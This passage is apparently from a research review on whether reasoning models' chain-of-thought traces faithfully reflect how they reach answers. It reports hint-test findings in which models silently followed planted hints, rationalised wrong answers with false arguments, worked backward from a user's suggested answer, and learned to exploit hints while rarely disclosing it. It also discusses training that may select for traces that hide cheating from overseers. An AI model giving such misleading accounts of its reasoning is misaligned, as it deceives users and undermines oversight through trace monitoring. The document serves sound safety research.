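This comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast. When the researchers altered the text before the boundary, they also deleted the text after it, so the model had no chance to correct the errors. The answer also still depends on the later part of the trace, since altering half of the numbers there changes the answer in 28% of runs.

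Both groups used probes to stop a model once it seemed to have committed to an answer. Boppana and colleagues cut DeepSeek-R1's tokens by 68% on MMLU and 50% on the science questions while keeping 97% of its accuracy. Scalena and colleagues cut up to 55% of the trace, depending on the model and the task. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, stopping early enough to cut 39% of the trace kept only 89% of the full accuracy, while a more cautious rule cut 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, the probe cut just 6%, and accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%.

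The two groups disagree about whether difficulty or the choice of model matters more, which may be because they selected different questions. Scalena and colleagues excluded every question that the model could answer correctly without a trace, and Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text on easy questions of this kind. The exclusion also makes Scalena and colleagues' result more striking, because the model often kept writing long after it reached its answer, even on questions where it needed a trace.

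Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, applied the logit lens, the method that Brauer and colleagues used on filler tokens, to nine models. At each step, they checked whether the network already favoured the correct answer and whether the text had stated it. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Some disagreement is harmless, because a derivation that ends with its answer doesn't state it earlier. But 58% of the mismatches involved steps that barely changed the internal signal, typically after the model had committed to an answer. Replacing the text of the clearest such steps with text from elsewhere left accuracy almost unchanged. Only 5.2% of the mismatches looked like silent error correction, where the internal signal and the text disagreed for a while and then agreed again.

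### Whether a decodable answer is a decision

A probe can find information that the network isn't using. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which probes recovered properties that a network didn't need for its task. In case A, for example, a probe might read 408 from the vectors for the question even though the model didn't use that signal and instead added 340 and 68.

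A probe may also seem to have found a model's decision when it has found only what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. A small model wrote a rationale with its reasoning mode switched off. Just before the rationale named a wrong candidate, their probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time (chance was about 23%). From the same vectors, it could identify the model's final answer only 22% of the time (chance was about 19%). The final answer became easy to identify just before the model wrote it.

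This is a serious problem for some probes, but probably less so for those in *Reasoning Theater*. Han, Kim and Jeon turned on reasoning mode in another small model, gave it MMLU questions and applied the probe to the whole trace so far. The final answer was then much easier to decode than the next candidate. Boppana and colleagues used a similar setup. They also had forced answers, which come from the model itself rather than from a probe.

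Forced answers have a different weakness, because asking the model to stop and answer is an intervention that may itself prompt a choice the model hadn't yet made. Forced answers can also differ from probe results. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that, on arithmetic with carried digits, the model's forced answer usually became reliably correct only near the end of the trace. It therefore warns against assuming that the model already prefers an answer just because a probe can read it early.

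Some decisions seem to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) used a probe to predict a model's decision from its internal vectors at several points in the trace. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the trace, no better than a method that used only the text. It scored 0.976 at the end, but by then the vectors may partly reflect what the model had just written.

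The best evidence that a decision predicted from a model's internal vectors affects its behaviour comes from changing those vectors. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from the vectors whether a model would call a software tool, in some cases before it had written any of its trace. They then pushed the vectors towards the opposite decision, which reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The trace often then justified the new choice. The early signal was clearly part of how the model decided when the reversal rate was near the top of this range, but when the rate was near the bottom, the signal may have been mostly a by-product or the push may have been too weak.

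### Steps that compute and steps that only narrate

Explainable AI usually attributes faithfulness to a method of explanation or to a single explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg allowed it to vary between tasks and inputs, but for a reasoning trace it must also be allowed to vary between steps. The steps before a commitment boundary may produce the answer, while those after it may only add narration, even though they read alike. There is then no good answer to whether the whole trace is faithful, and it makes even less sense to ask whether a model is.

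A model's average can also hide large differences between tasks. Qwen3-32B scores 73% on *RFEval* overall, but 25% on code and 90% on legal decisions. Li and colleagues similarly found larger differences between sets of questions than between models. A hospital or court that wanted to rely on traces would therefore learn little from an overall score and would need tests on its own kind of question.

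Even a single step can be labeled "narration" too soon. Suppose the trace for 17 × 24 continued with "Let me check: 408 ÷ 17 = 24, so that's right." Cutting the trace before this line would leave the answer unchanged, so the line would count as narration under the test. Yet if the total had been wrong, the check might have corrected it. A tester could find out by changing the total to 418 just before the check and letting the model continue. If the model catches the error, the check works, and the original trace had no error to correct. If the model writes that 418 ÷ 17 = 24 and carries on, the line only looks like a check.

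## Disclosure of what influenced the answer

Disclosure means that the trace states the factors that influenced the answer. Disclosure fails in Case C of the multiplication example, where the model copies the friend's 408 and writes steps to fit, because the trace's three lines never mention the friend. Trace-editing tests can't reliably detect this kind of failure.

A trace can have either disclosure or causal dependence without the other. In every cell of this table, the friend's remark led the model to answer 408.

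| | The trace discloses the friend's influence | The trace doesn't mention the friend |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer depends on the trace** | The model writes "The friend says 408, so the second product should be 408 − 340 = 68", and later passes add 340 and 68. | The model chooses 68 to fit the friend's 408 but writes "17 × 4 = 68", and later passes add 340 and 68. |
| **The answer doesn't depend on the trace** | The model writes "I'll trust the friend on this", but would have copied 408 from the prompt without that sentence. | The model copies 408 from the prompt, and the three lines have no effect on the answer. |

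The sentence "I'll trust the friend on this" accurately reports what happened, but deleting it would not change the answer, so a tester might call the trace unfaithful. The trace with the disguised 68 would pass the same deletion test even though it misleads the reader.

### Testing disclosure with a planted hint

To check whether a trace discloses an influence, a researcher has to know what the influence was. For an ordinary question nobody knows this, so researchers plant an influence of their own. The hint test has four steps:

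1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, say B.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to B.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, read the second trace and decide whether it discloses the hint.

The result is a rate:

disclosure rate = switches to the hinted option that the trace discloses ÷ all switches to the hinted option

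The rate would mean very little without the third step. If the model still answers A, the hint didn't change the answer, so a trace that doesn't mention the hint omits nothing important. If the model had answered B from the start, nobody could tell whether the hint contributed to the second answer. The friend's correct 408 is therefore useless as a test, because a capable model would answer 408 anyway. The friend would have to suggest 418, and the tester would count only the runs in which the model answered 418.

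Models sometimes switch answers by chance. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models changed their answers about 1% to 5% of the time because of randomness or small changes in wording, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when a hint was present. If 10% of answers move to the hinted option and 2% would have moved there anyway, the hint did not influence a fifth of the counted switches, and a reasoning trace that doesn't mention the hint is accurate on that point in those cases.

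### Results for reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023, on models that wrote a chain of thought only when prompted. In one condition, they reordered the options so the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever option the model had picked.

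Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic repeated the test with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Their hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option, fake metadata containing the answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use what it found. Averaged across all hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%.

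They also trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that if it relied more on its trace, it would also disclose more. Disclosure rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by a hint. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they disclosed using the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead. So the lack of pressure on the trace that Korbak and colleagues describe doesn't by itself produce disclosure.

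Chua and Evans found that reasoning models disclosed what influenced their answers much more often than ordinary models from the same developers. When a Stanford professor's opinion had changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed this 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Their judge counted a trace as disclosure only if it indicated that the model would otherwise have chosen differently, so repeating the professor's opinion wasn't enough. One of Google's reasoning models met this standard by writing "Let's work backward from the professor's answer".

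The 59% figure applies only to the professor hint. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with every other hint for which Chua and Evans give a figure in their main text, and no model did well when the user objected to its first answer and asked "Are you sure?"

Chua and Evans suspect that the ordinary models' training explains part of the difference. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a program that scores the whole response, including the reasoning. The reward model has no information that a hint changed the answer, so it may penalize a mention of a professor as an error or as needless hesitation. To test this, Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, one that disclosed a hint and one that didn't, and its scores strongly favored the ones that didn't. They used GPT-4o as a stand-in because they had no access to the developers' actual reward models.

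Young ran the largest of these tests in *Lie to Me*, with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The five types that added text to the prompt produced 10,276 switches to the hinted option. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these switches, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their disclosure rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

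Disclosure varied considerably with the type of hint. It was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, and 53.9% when the hint was an expert's recommendation. It was 77.7% when the prompt included the answer expected by an automatic grader, and 79.4% when the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models were more open about using a leaked answer than about deferring to an expert or to their own supposed earlier choice.

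DeepSeek-R1 appears in all three studies, with very different results:

| Source | Hint | Disclosure by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Average over all types | 39% |
| Anthropic | Class including unauthorised access | 19% |
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | Long argument for the option | 34% |
| Chua and Evans | Black square beside the option | 25% |
| Chua and Evans | Answer inserted as the model's own | 6% |
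| Young | Average over five types | 74.8% |

Young offers three explanations for the difference between his 74.8% disclosure rate and the earlier 39%. His hints were more explicit, and the one about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information. The version of DeepSeek-R1 may have changed. His judge also applied a broader definition of disclosure. His data can't separate these explanations, so the increase doesn't show that the model improved.

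Nearly all of this evidence concerns wrong hints. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern holds more widely, a model that copied the friend's correct 408 would be especially unlikely to mention it.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Researchers using the hint test infer an influence from two answers. Lindsey and colleagues could trace the influence inside the network in the trigonometry case, where Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a derivation ending in the user's suggested answer of 4. The model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

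The written derivation goes from the cosine to the answer, but the network worked in the reverse order. It got the cosine value, 0.8, by dividing the user's suggested answer, 4, by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals for the 4, the 5 or the division, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model wrote a derivation that ended in the new one. On a different problem, which required the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

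This is strong evidence that the trace misrepresented where the 0.8 came from, and it doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the text. But it comes from a single prompt, which the researchers chose with a good idea of what they would find. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for the same behaviour across several families of models. Probes trained on the models' internal vectors could predict, before a model had written any of its trace, whether it would rationalise a hinted answer. They could also identify such cases when the trace gave little sign of them. As with other probes, this shows that the information was present, but not how much the model used it.

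### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, since few users give a model the answer along with the question. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for undisclosed influences on answers to questions without hints. They asked a model whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. They filtered the questions so that a model couldn't answer "yes" to both or "no" to both without contradicting itself.

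In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered "no", this time incorrectly. Either trace might convince a reader who saw it alone. The model answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126.

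Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question and flagged a pair if it met three criteria. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%. It also had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning. Meeting all three criteria suggests that a general preference for one answer produced the errors and that the model built its arguments to fit that preference.

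They tested 15 frontier models on 4,834 pairs. GPT-4o-mini had the most flagged pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, or about 18 pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled had 0.04%, or two pairs. Claude's rate rose slightly when it was allowed many more thinking tokens. It then invented reasons to answer some questions that it had declined for lack of information under the smaller limit.

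Some of this could be innocent, since a change of wording might lead a model to recall different facts and so honestly reach a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this doesn't fully explain the results, because the changes systematically favour one answer and probes could partly detect the leaning before the reasoning began. They call what they measure "behavioural" faithfulness. A model whose answers never contradict one another might still reach them by a process that its traces don't describe, so a rate of 0.04% doesn't mean that 99.96% of the traces are accurate.

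### Why 0.37% and 39% are compatible

DeepSeek-R1 looks almost perfectly faithful in one study and mostly unfaithful in the other. But 39% is a rate of disclosure, and the comparable rate of omission is 61%. The two studies also divide by different things:

hint test: undisclosed switches ÷ switches to the hinted option

contradictory pairs: flagged pairs ÷ all pairs

The hint test leaves out every question on which the hint had no visible effect. Arcuschin and colleagues include every pair, and on most pairs the model probably has no strong leaning to disclose. Suppose a hint changes 20 answers out of 100, and 12 of those 20 traces don't mention it. The undisclosed rate on the hint test would be 60%, but only 12% of all the traces would contain an undisclosed switch. Without a planted hint, that share would presumably be lower.

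The two studies also count different events. An undisclosed switch is a single trace with a known cause, whereas a flagged pair is a pattern across 20 responses whose cause the researchers infer. The criteria for flagging a pair deliberately exclude leanings too weak to change many answers. Nobody can calculate a hint-style rate for ordinary questions, because nobody knows how many answers a hidden leaning changed, whether or not the trace mentioned it. So neither study gives the probability that a trace from everyday use leaves out something important. The hint test is better evidence of what happens once a simple influence has changed an answer, while the contradictory pairs are better evidence that such influences exist without anyone planting them.

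### Is silence the same as misdescription?

Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) argue that the hint test confuses incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. A trace has to compress the network's parallel computation into a series of sentences. In their view, it can leave out the hint and still accurately describe the part of the process it covers.

They tested the objection mainly on three small non-reasoning models, using a professor's opinion, metadata and black squares as hints. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the relevant traces were unfaithful. But when they replaced the traces that didn't disclose the hint with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In a larger model or a reasoning model, the share reached 72%. Where the answer changed, it had depended on the trace, so by this measure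 the trace was faithful.

They then separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace. Let p be the probability of the hinted option:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(question, original trace)

indirect effect = p(question, trace written with hint) − p(question, original trace)

The professor's opinion had an indirect effect on all three small models, even though their traces never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata that contained the answer, but smaller for black squares. These are averages, but they suggest that real cases fall into both of the undisclosed cells in the table above.

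The indirect effect shows that these traces affected the answers rather than being added after a decision, but not that they were accurate. The disguised 68 in case C is inaccurate, and it also carries the friend's influence to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava have good evidence that the answers depend on the traces, but the hint test doesn't test for that.

Their other experiment speaks more directly to disclosure. If a trace leaves out the hint only because it had to leave out something, other traces for the same question should sometimes include it. So they sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would disclose it. With n such responses, c of which disclose the hint, this is

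faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor's opinion, one model went from a low rate with a single response to about 90% with 16. The other two small models stayed below 50%. For metadata and black squares, extra samples made almost no difference in the small models, though they helped a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, somewhat.

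This measure would rise with more attempts even if disclosure were random. A model that disclosed the hint in 13% of its traces, independently each time, would do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance should produce similar growth for every type of hint, but a type with a disclosure rate near zero would show almost no growth. A user also normally reads only one trace, so it helps little that the model might have disclosed the hint in another. Lack of space seems unlikely to explain the omissions, since in the Anthropic experiments the traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it.

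### No trace can list everything

The objection is right on the general point that no finite text could list everything that influenced an answer. An answer depends on every weight in the network and on a huge number of features of the prompt, many of which shift the probabilities only slightly. Each sentence added to the list would also come from further forward passes with influences of their own. If disclosure required a complete list, every trace would fail, and the result would be uninformative.

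Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to disclose all the critical causal factors, though not every factor, and to describe correctly how they led to the answer. In their triangle example, the planted total of 32 cm is the reason the answer is wrong, so leaving it out is more than compression. They acknowledge that Zaman and Srivastava have a point about hint tests overstating unfaithfulness, but answer that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

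They also distinguish omissions by what a reader can still learn from the trace. When a model rationalises a hinted answer, they call the trace actively misleading, because it presents a decision process that didn't produce the answer. When a model takes an internal shortcut, they regard the trace as "lossy, not false", and potentially useful if someone checks it. One of their examples of a shortcut fits this description poorly, because Claude 3.5 Haiku not only left out its lookup table for 36 + 59 but also wrote that it had carried the one, which it apparently hadn't done.

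This reply addresses the complaint that the standard is impossible to meet, but it gives less guidance on which factors are critical. That question doesn't arise in the hint test, because nobody would dispute that the planted hint is critical.

### Three classifiers and the same 10,276 switches

Even when the influence on an answer is obvious, researchers have to decide what counts as disclosing it. Suppose the friend suggests 418 and the model writes, "The friend says 418. Let me check. 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, and 340 + 78 = 418, so the friend is right." The trace mentions the friend but presents the calculation as an independent check, when the model had made up the 78 to reach 418.

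In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three classifiers on the 10,276 switches from *Lie to Me*. A keyword search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found disclosure in 74.4%. A combined method, which passed the cases the search missed to a panel of three language models, found it in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer, found it in 69.7%. The 74.4% may be too low, because Young's breakdown of the keyword results by type of hint averages about 82%.

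The disagreement was greatest for the expert's recommendation, where the combined method found disclosure in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. The combined method counted a disclosure that Claude rejected in 883 cases, and the reverse happened in only 2. So nearly all of these traces mentioned the expert, but many didn't clearly treat the recommendation as a reason. The two methods would also disagree about the example with the friend's 418.

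The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the combined method but seventh by Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth by the combined method and third by Claude. A claim that one model is more faithful than another may therefore depend on the classifier, and small differences between studies mean little.

Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct, and each suits a different purpose. A mention is enough for someone who wants a warning that a hint was present, because it shows them where to look. Someone who wants to know why the model chose its answer needs the stricter standard. But a strict judge has only the text, so it can establish only that the trace presents the hint as a reason. It can also make mistakes. When Zaman and Srivastava checked their own judge against human labels, only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real,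 and it identified only 31% of the real ones. They repeated their main comparisons on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### Which omissions should count

One natural answer is that an omission matters more when the factor had more effect. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to models that answer questions about images. The researchers removed one object from each picture, such as a backpack, and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

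shift = ½ × the sum, over all answers, of |probability before − probability after|

They then calculated the correlation between how much an object shifted the answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. A high correlation means the model tends to mention the objects that matter and skip those that don't. This test is fairer than requiring the model to mention every influence, and it penalises a model that mentions everything. The explanations often left out objects that had changed the answer a lot and mentioned others that had hardly mattered. Explanations the models wrote after answering correlated more strongly with the shifts than those they wrote before. The experiment didn't cover reasoning models' own traces, so it isn't evidence that those are worse than post-hoc explanations.

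The size of a factor's effect can't be the only criterion for whether omitting it is serious. The 24 in "17 × 24" has a large effect on the answer, but any reader assumes that the model used it. The friend's remark is different because the trace looks like a calculation from the two numbers alone. An omission is serious when the factor changed the answer and a reader who knew about it would trust the answer less or trust it for different reasons. A leaked answer key and a professor's opinion that overrode the model's own conclusion both meet this standard. An internal lookup table for small sums usually doesn't, unless the reader is studying how the model does arithmetic.

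Task difficulty also affects whether a trace discloses an influence. A model can follow a simple hint without writing about it, and Chen and colleagues caution that their questions weren't hard enough to require a trace. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* calls faithfulness in every situation "a very high bar" that most safety analyses might not need. Complex influences may also be harder to leave out of a trace than the simple ones in hint tests.

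A factor can be worth disclosing even when the answer is right. If the user mentioned the friend's 408 to check it, they will take the model's 408 as a second opinion, which it isn't if the model copied the number.

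## Plausibility and what readers take from a trace

The three lines of working for 17 × 24 can persuade a user that the model calculated the product itself, even if it copied the friend's 408. People made heat-maps to show to others, so it was natural to ask how convincing they were. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, by contrast, doesn't reward a trace for convincing anyone. If a trace is still convincing, that is probably because the model learned from human writing, so its working looks like a person's.

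A trace can convince a reader that 408 is correct, or that the model got 408 by adding 340 and 68. Only the second belief is about faithfulness, but someone who just wants to know the product will mostly care about the first.

### How training affects the way a trace reads

Training pushes the explanation in a reasoning model's final answer toward what pleases readers just as much as it pushes a prompted trace. It pushes the model's reasoning trace less, but Korbak and colleagues point out that it can still shape that trace through direct rewards, through raters who see the trace, and through the weights the trace shares with the answer.

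Another indirect pressure builds up over several training runs. If developers read traces to find the tasks on which a model cheats, fix those tasks and train again, they will address only the cheating that the traces reveal. They may therefore gradually select for traces that don't reveal cheating. Showing traces to users could add to the pressure, since a company may want to train away anything that looks unsafe or embarrassing. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing them.

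DeepSeek's models illustrate how much these choices can matter. The company first used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose output had "poor readability, and language mixing", according to the developers' report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They began training DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, "human-aligned" thinking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) says these included R1-Zero traces that human annotators had corrected. The developers then rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says they based this reward on the proportion of words in the target language. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance but made its traces more readable, according to passages quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

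Researchers often use DeepSeek-R1's traces to study how readers respond to reasoning traces, but its developers trained the model partly to make its traces readable. Grading traces on how they look can make them more plausible without making them more faithful to the model's reasoning.

### Plausible, legible and valid traces

A trace is plausible if it convinces its reader, legible if the reader can easily follow it, and valid if its steps lead to its conclusion. These properties often occur together but don't have to. The invented traces below are for a reader who knows school arithmetic but not binary numbers.

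| Trace for 17 × 24 | Legible? | Valid? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17 and 24 are lucky numbers, so the answer is 500." | Yes | No | No |
| "100010000 + 10001000 = 110011000" | No | Yes | No |
| Six pages of dense algebra with a mistake on page four, ending "I've checked this twice, and it's 418." | No | No | Yes |

The second trace adds 17 × 16 and 17 × 8 in binary and correctly gets 408. The third might convince a reader who can't follow its algebra but takes its length and tone as signs of care. Whether a trace is correct or convincing doesn't determine whether it is faithful.

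Legibility also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers have defined legibility inconsistently, and that a trace can be coherent from one line to the next but skip reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. A strong model may therefore be a poor judge of whether a person could follow the trace.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what people find clear with what helps a model learn. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time, using DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or correct traces that a program generated from the relevant facts. They also asked 25 people to rate each type of text. People rated R1's traces 3.46 out of 5 on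 whether they could follow each step without confusion, and rated the program's traces 4.84. Yet R1's traces were the best training material for three of the four models, and the program's were among the worst.

This is good evidence that a text can be useful to a model without being easy for people to read. It is weaker evidence that clear traces would harm the model that writes them, because the models in the experiment learned from another model's text. Bhambri and colleagues also asked people to rate "faithfulness", but their questions, about gaps in the reasoning and consistency with the given facts, were closer to measuring validity. People can't judge faithfulness just by reading a trace.

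### How much traces persuade people

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both kinds of conviction in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. The participants had studied these subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each of five groups saw something different alongside the answers, and all participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an answer was right.

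| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| A post-hoc argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Post-hoc arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

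People rated the trace as the least helpful account of how the AI reached its answer and the post-hoc argument as the most helpful. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument and had no part in producing the answer. The argument is a clear case of plausibility without faithfulness, and it was more plausible than the trace.

Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. These figures don't support the statement in the paper's summary that traces made people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness". With 25 people in each group, even the 15-point increase is uncertain. The data still give reason for caution, because when participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

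In a larger experiment, showing people an AI's reasoning did make them defer too much. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to make simulated hiring decisions with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half, participants could see a rating of each candidate's personality, and they knew the AI couldn't. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a short version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. The personality rating improved accuracy in all three conditions, but the gain fell from 18.2 percentage points with no reasoning to 15.0 with the long version.

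The effect is small, and the text was an edited version of Gemini's reasoning. But the participants had a specific reason to discount the advice, and seeing the reasoning made them discount it less. The content of the reasoning can't have justified this change, because the AI still had no information about personality.

Readers may also fail to check a trace carefully when they most need to. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who agreed with a model's judgement were less likely to examine its reasoning. People who missed an error planted in the reasoning trusted the model almost as much as people who read reasoning with no planted error.

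### Which sentences readers think mattered

Someone who follows a trace usually forms an idea of which sentences led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether these ideas match the way the model used its text. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school mathematics problems, all of which the models could solve. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a chosen target sentence again. With q for the question, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ for the sentences before the target, and M for the sentence the model writes next, the rule was:

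the target depends on s꜀ if M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀) differ in meaning

The model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling couldn't cause a difference. Another language model rated how similar the two versions were, and the researchers used only clear cases. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written it again.

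Eighty people took the test, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. They all answered the same 50 questions. Each question marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which would change the target if it were missing, and participants had to pick that sentence. As a hint, they also saw how the changed version began.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. A scientific background, experience with AI and spending longer on a question didn't help. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but those choices were right only about 40% of the time.

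The average hides a large difference between the models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is worse than guessing, so their expectations seem to have led them away from the right sentence. But the statistical comparison accounted for differences between participants, not between questions. With only 50 questions, a few unusual ones could explain much of the gap.

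Some of the questions were odd. In one problem, Carla's computer restarts while she is downloading a file, and she has to begin again. The target sentence was a question about whether she loses all her progress. Most participants chose the earlier sentence describing the restart, which is surely what the target is about. The correct choice was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model wrote "Let me break it down step by step", which more or less restored it. The question about lost progress might have followed soon afterwards. The model didn't need the sentence describing the restart because the problem contained the same information.

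When readers ask what a sentence depends on, they usually mean where its content came from. The deletion test identifies text whose removal changes what the model writes next. These can differ when a fact appears twice or the model restores a deleted line.

In another question, the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" and it depended on "Okay, let's see", at the very start of the trace. This dependence may be real but very unlike human reasoning, or it may come from a near tie. If "Wait" and "Therefore" were almost equally probable at that point, nearly any edit could reverse their order, and a model that always takes the most probable token would then write a completely different sentence.

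Levy and colleagues told participants the exact rule and gave them the hint, so nobody had to guess what "depend" meant. The study is good evidence that people can't predict what a model would write if a sentence were missing. That matters to anyone who reads a trace and concludes that the model would have continued differently without a particular line. The study is much weaker evidence that readers are wrong about where the content of a sentence came from. The problems were easy for the models, so the traces may have contained few steps the models needed.

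### Steps that change the chance of an answer

Du and colleagues, in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure importance without deleting anything. They stop a trace before and after a step, let the model finish it 50 times from each point, and count how often it reaches its original final answer:

importance of a step = P(final answer | text including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step)

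In one step of a trace for a competition geometry problem, the model suggested that the problem setup might contain an error and proposed checking again. This step didn't change the probability. In a later step, the model suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It had given a coordinate the wrong sign, so this step raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues describe the two steps as indistinguishable from the text alone. That is a slight exaggeration, since the second step names a particular point and a careful reader might take it more seriously. But a reader couldn't tell from the wording that the first step had no effect and the second nearly settled the answer.

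They then asked language models to pick out the important steps, defined as those that very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified. Even a perfect judge couldn't get a perfect score, because the importance values are estimates from 50 attempts, so the researchers calculated the highest score a judge could expect. The best judge without special training scored a ninth of that ceiling on one set of problems and a sixth on another.

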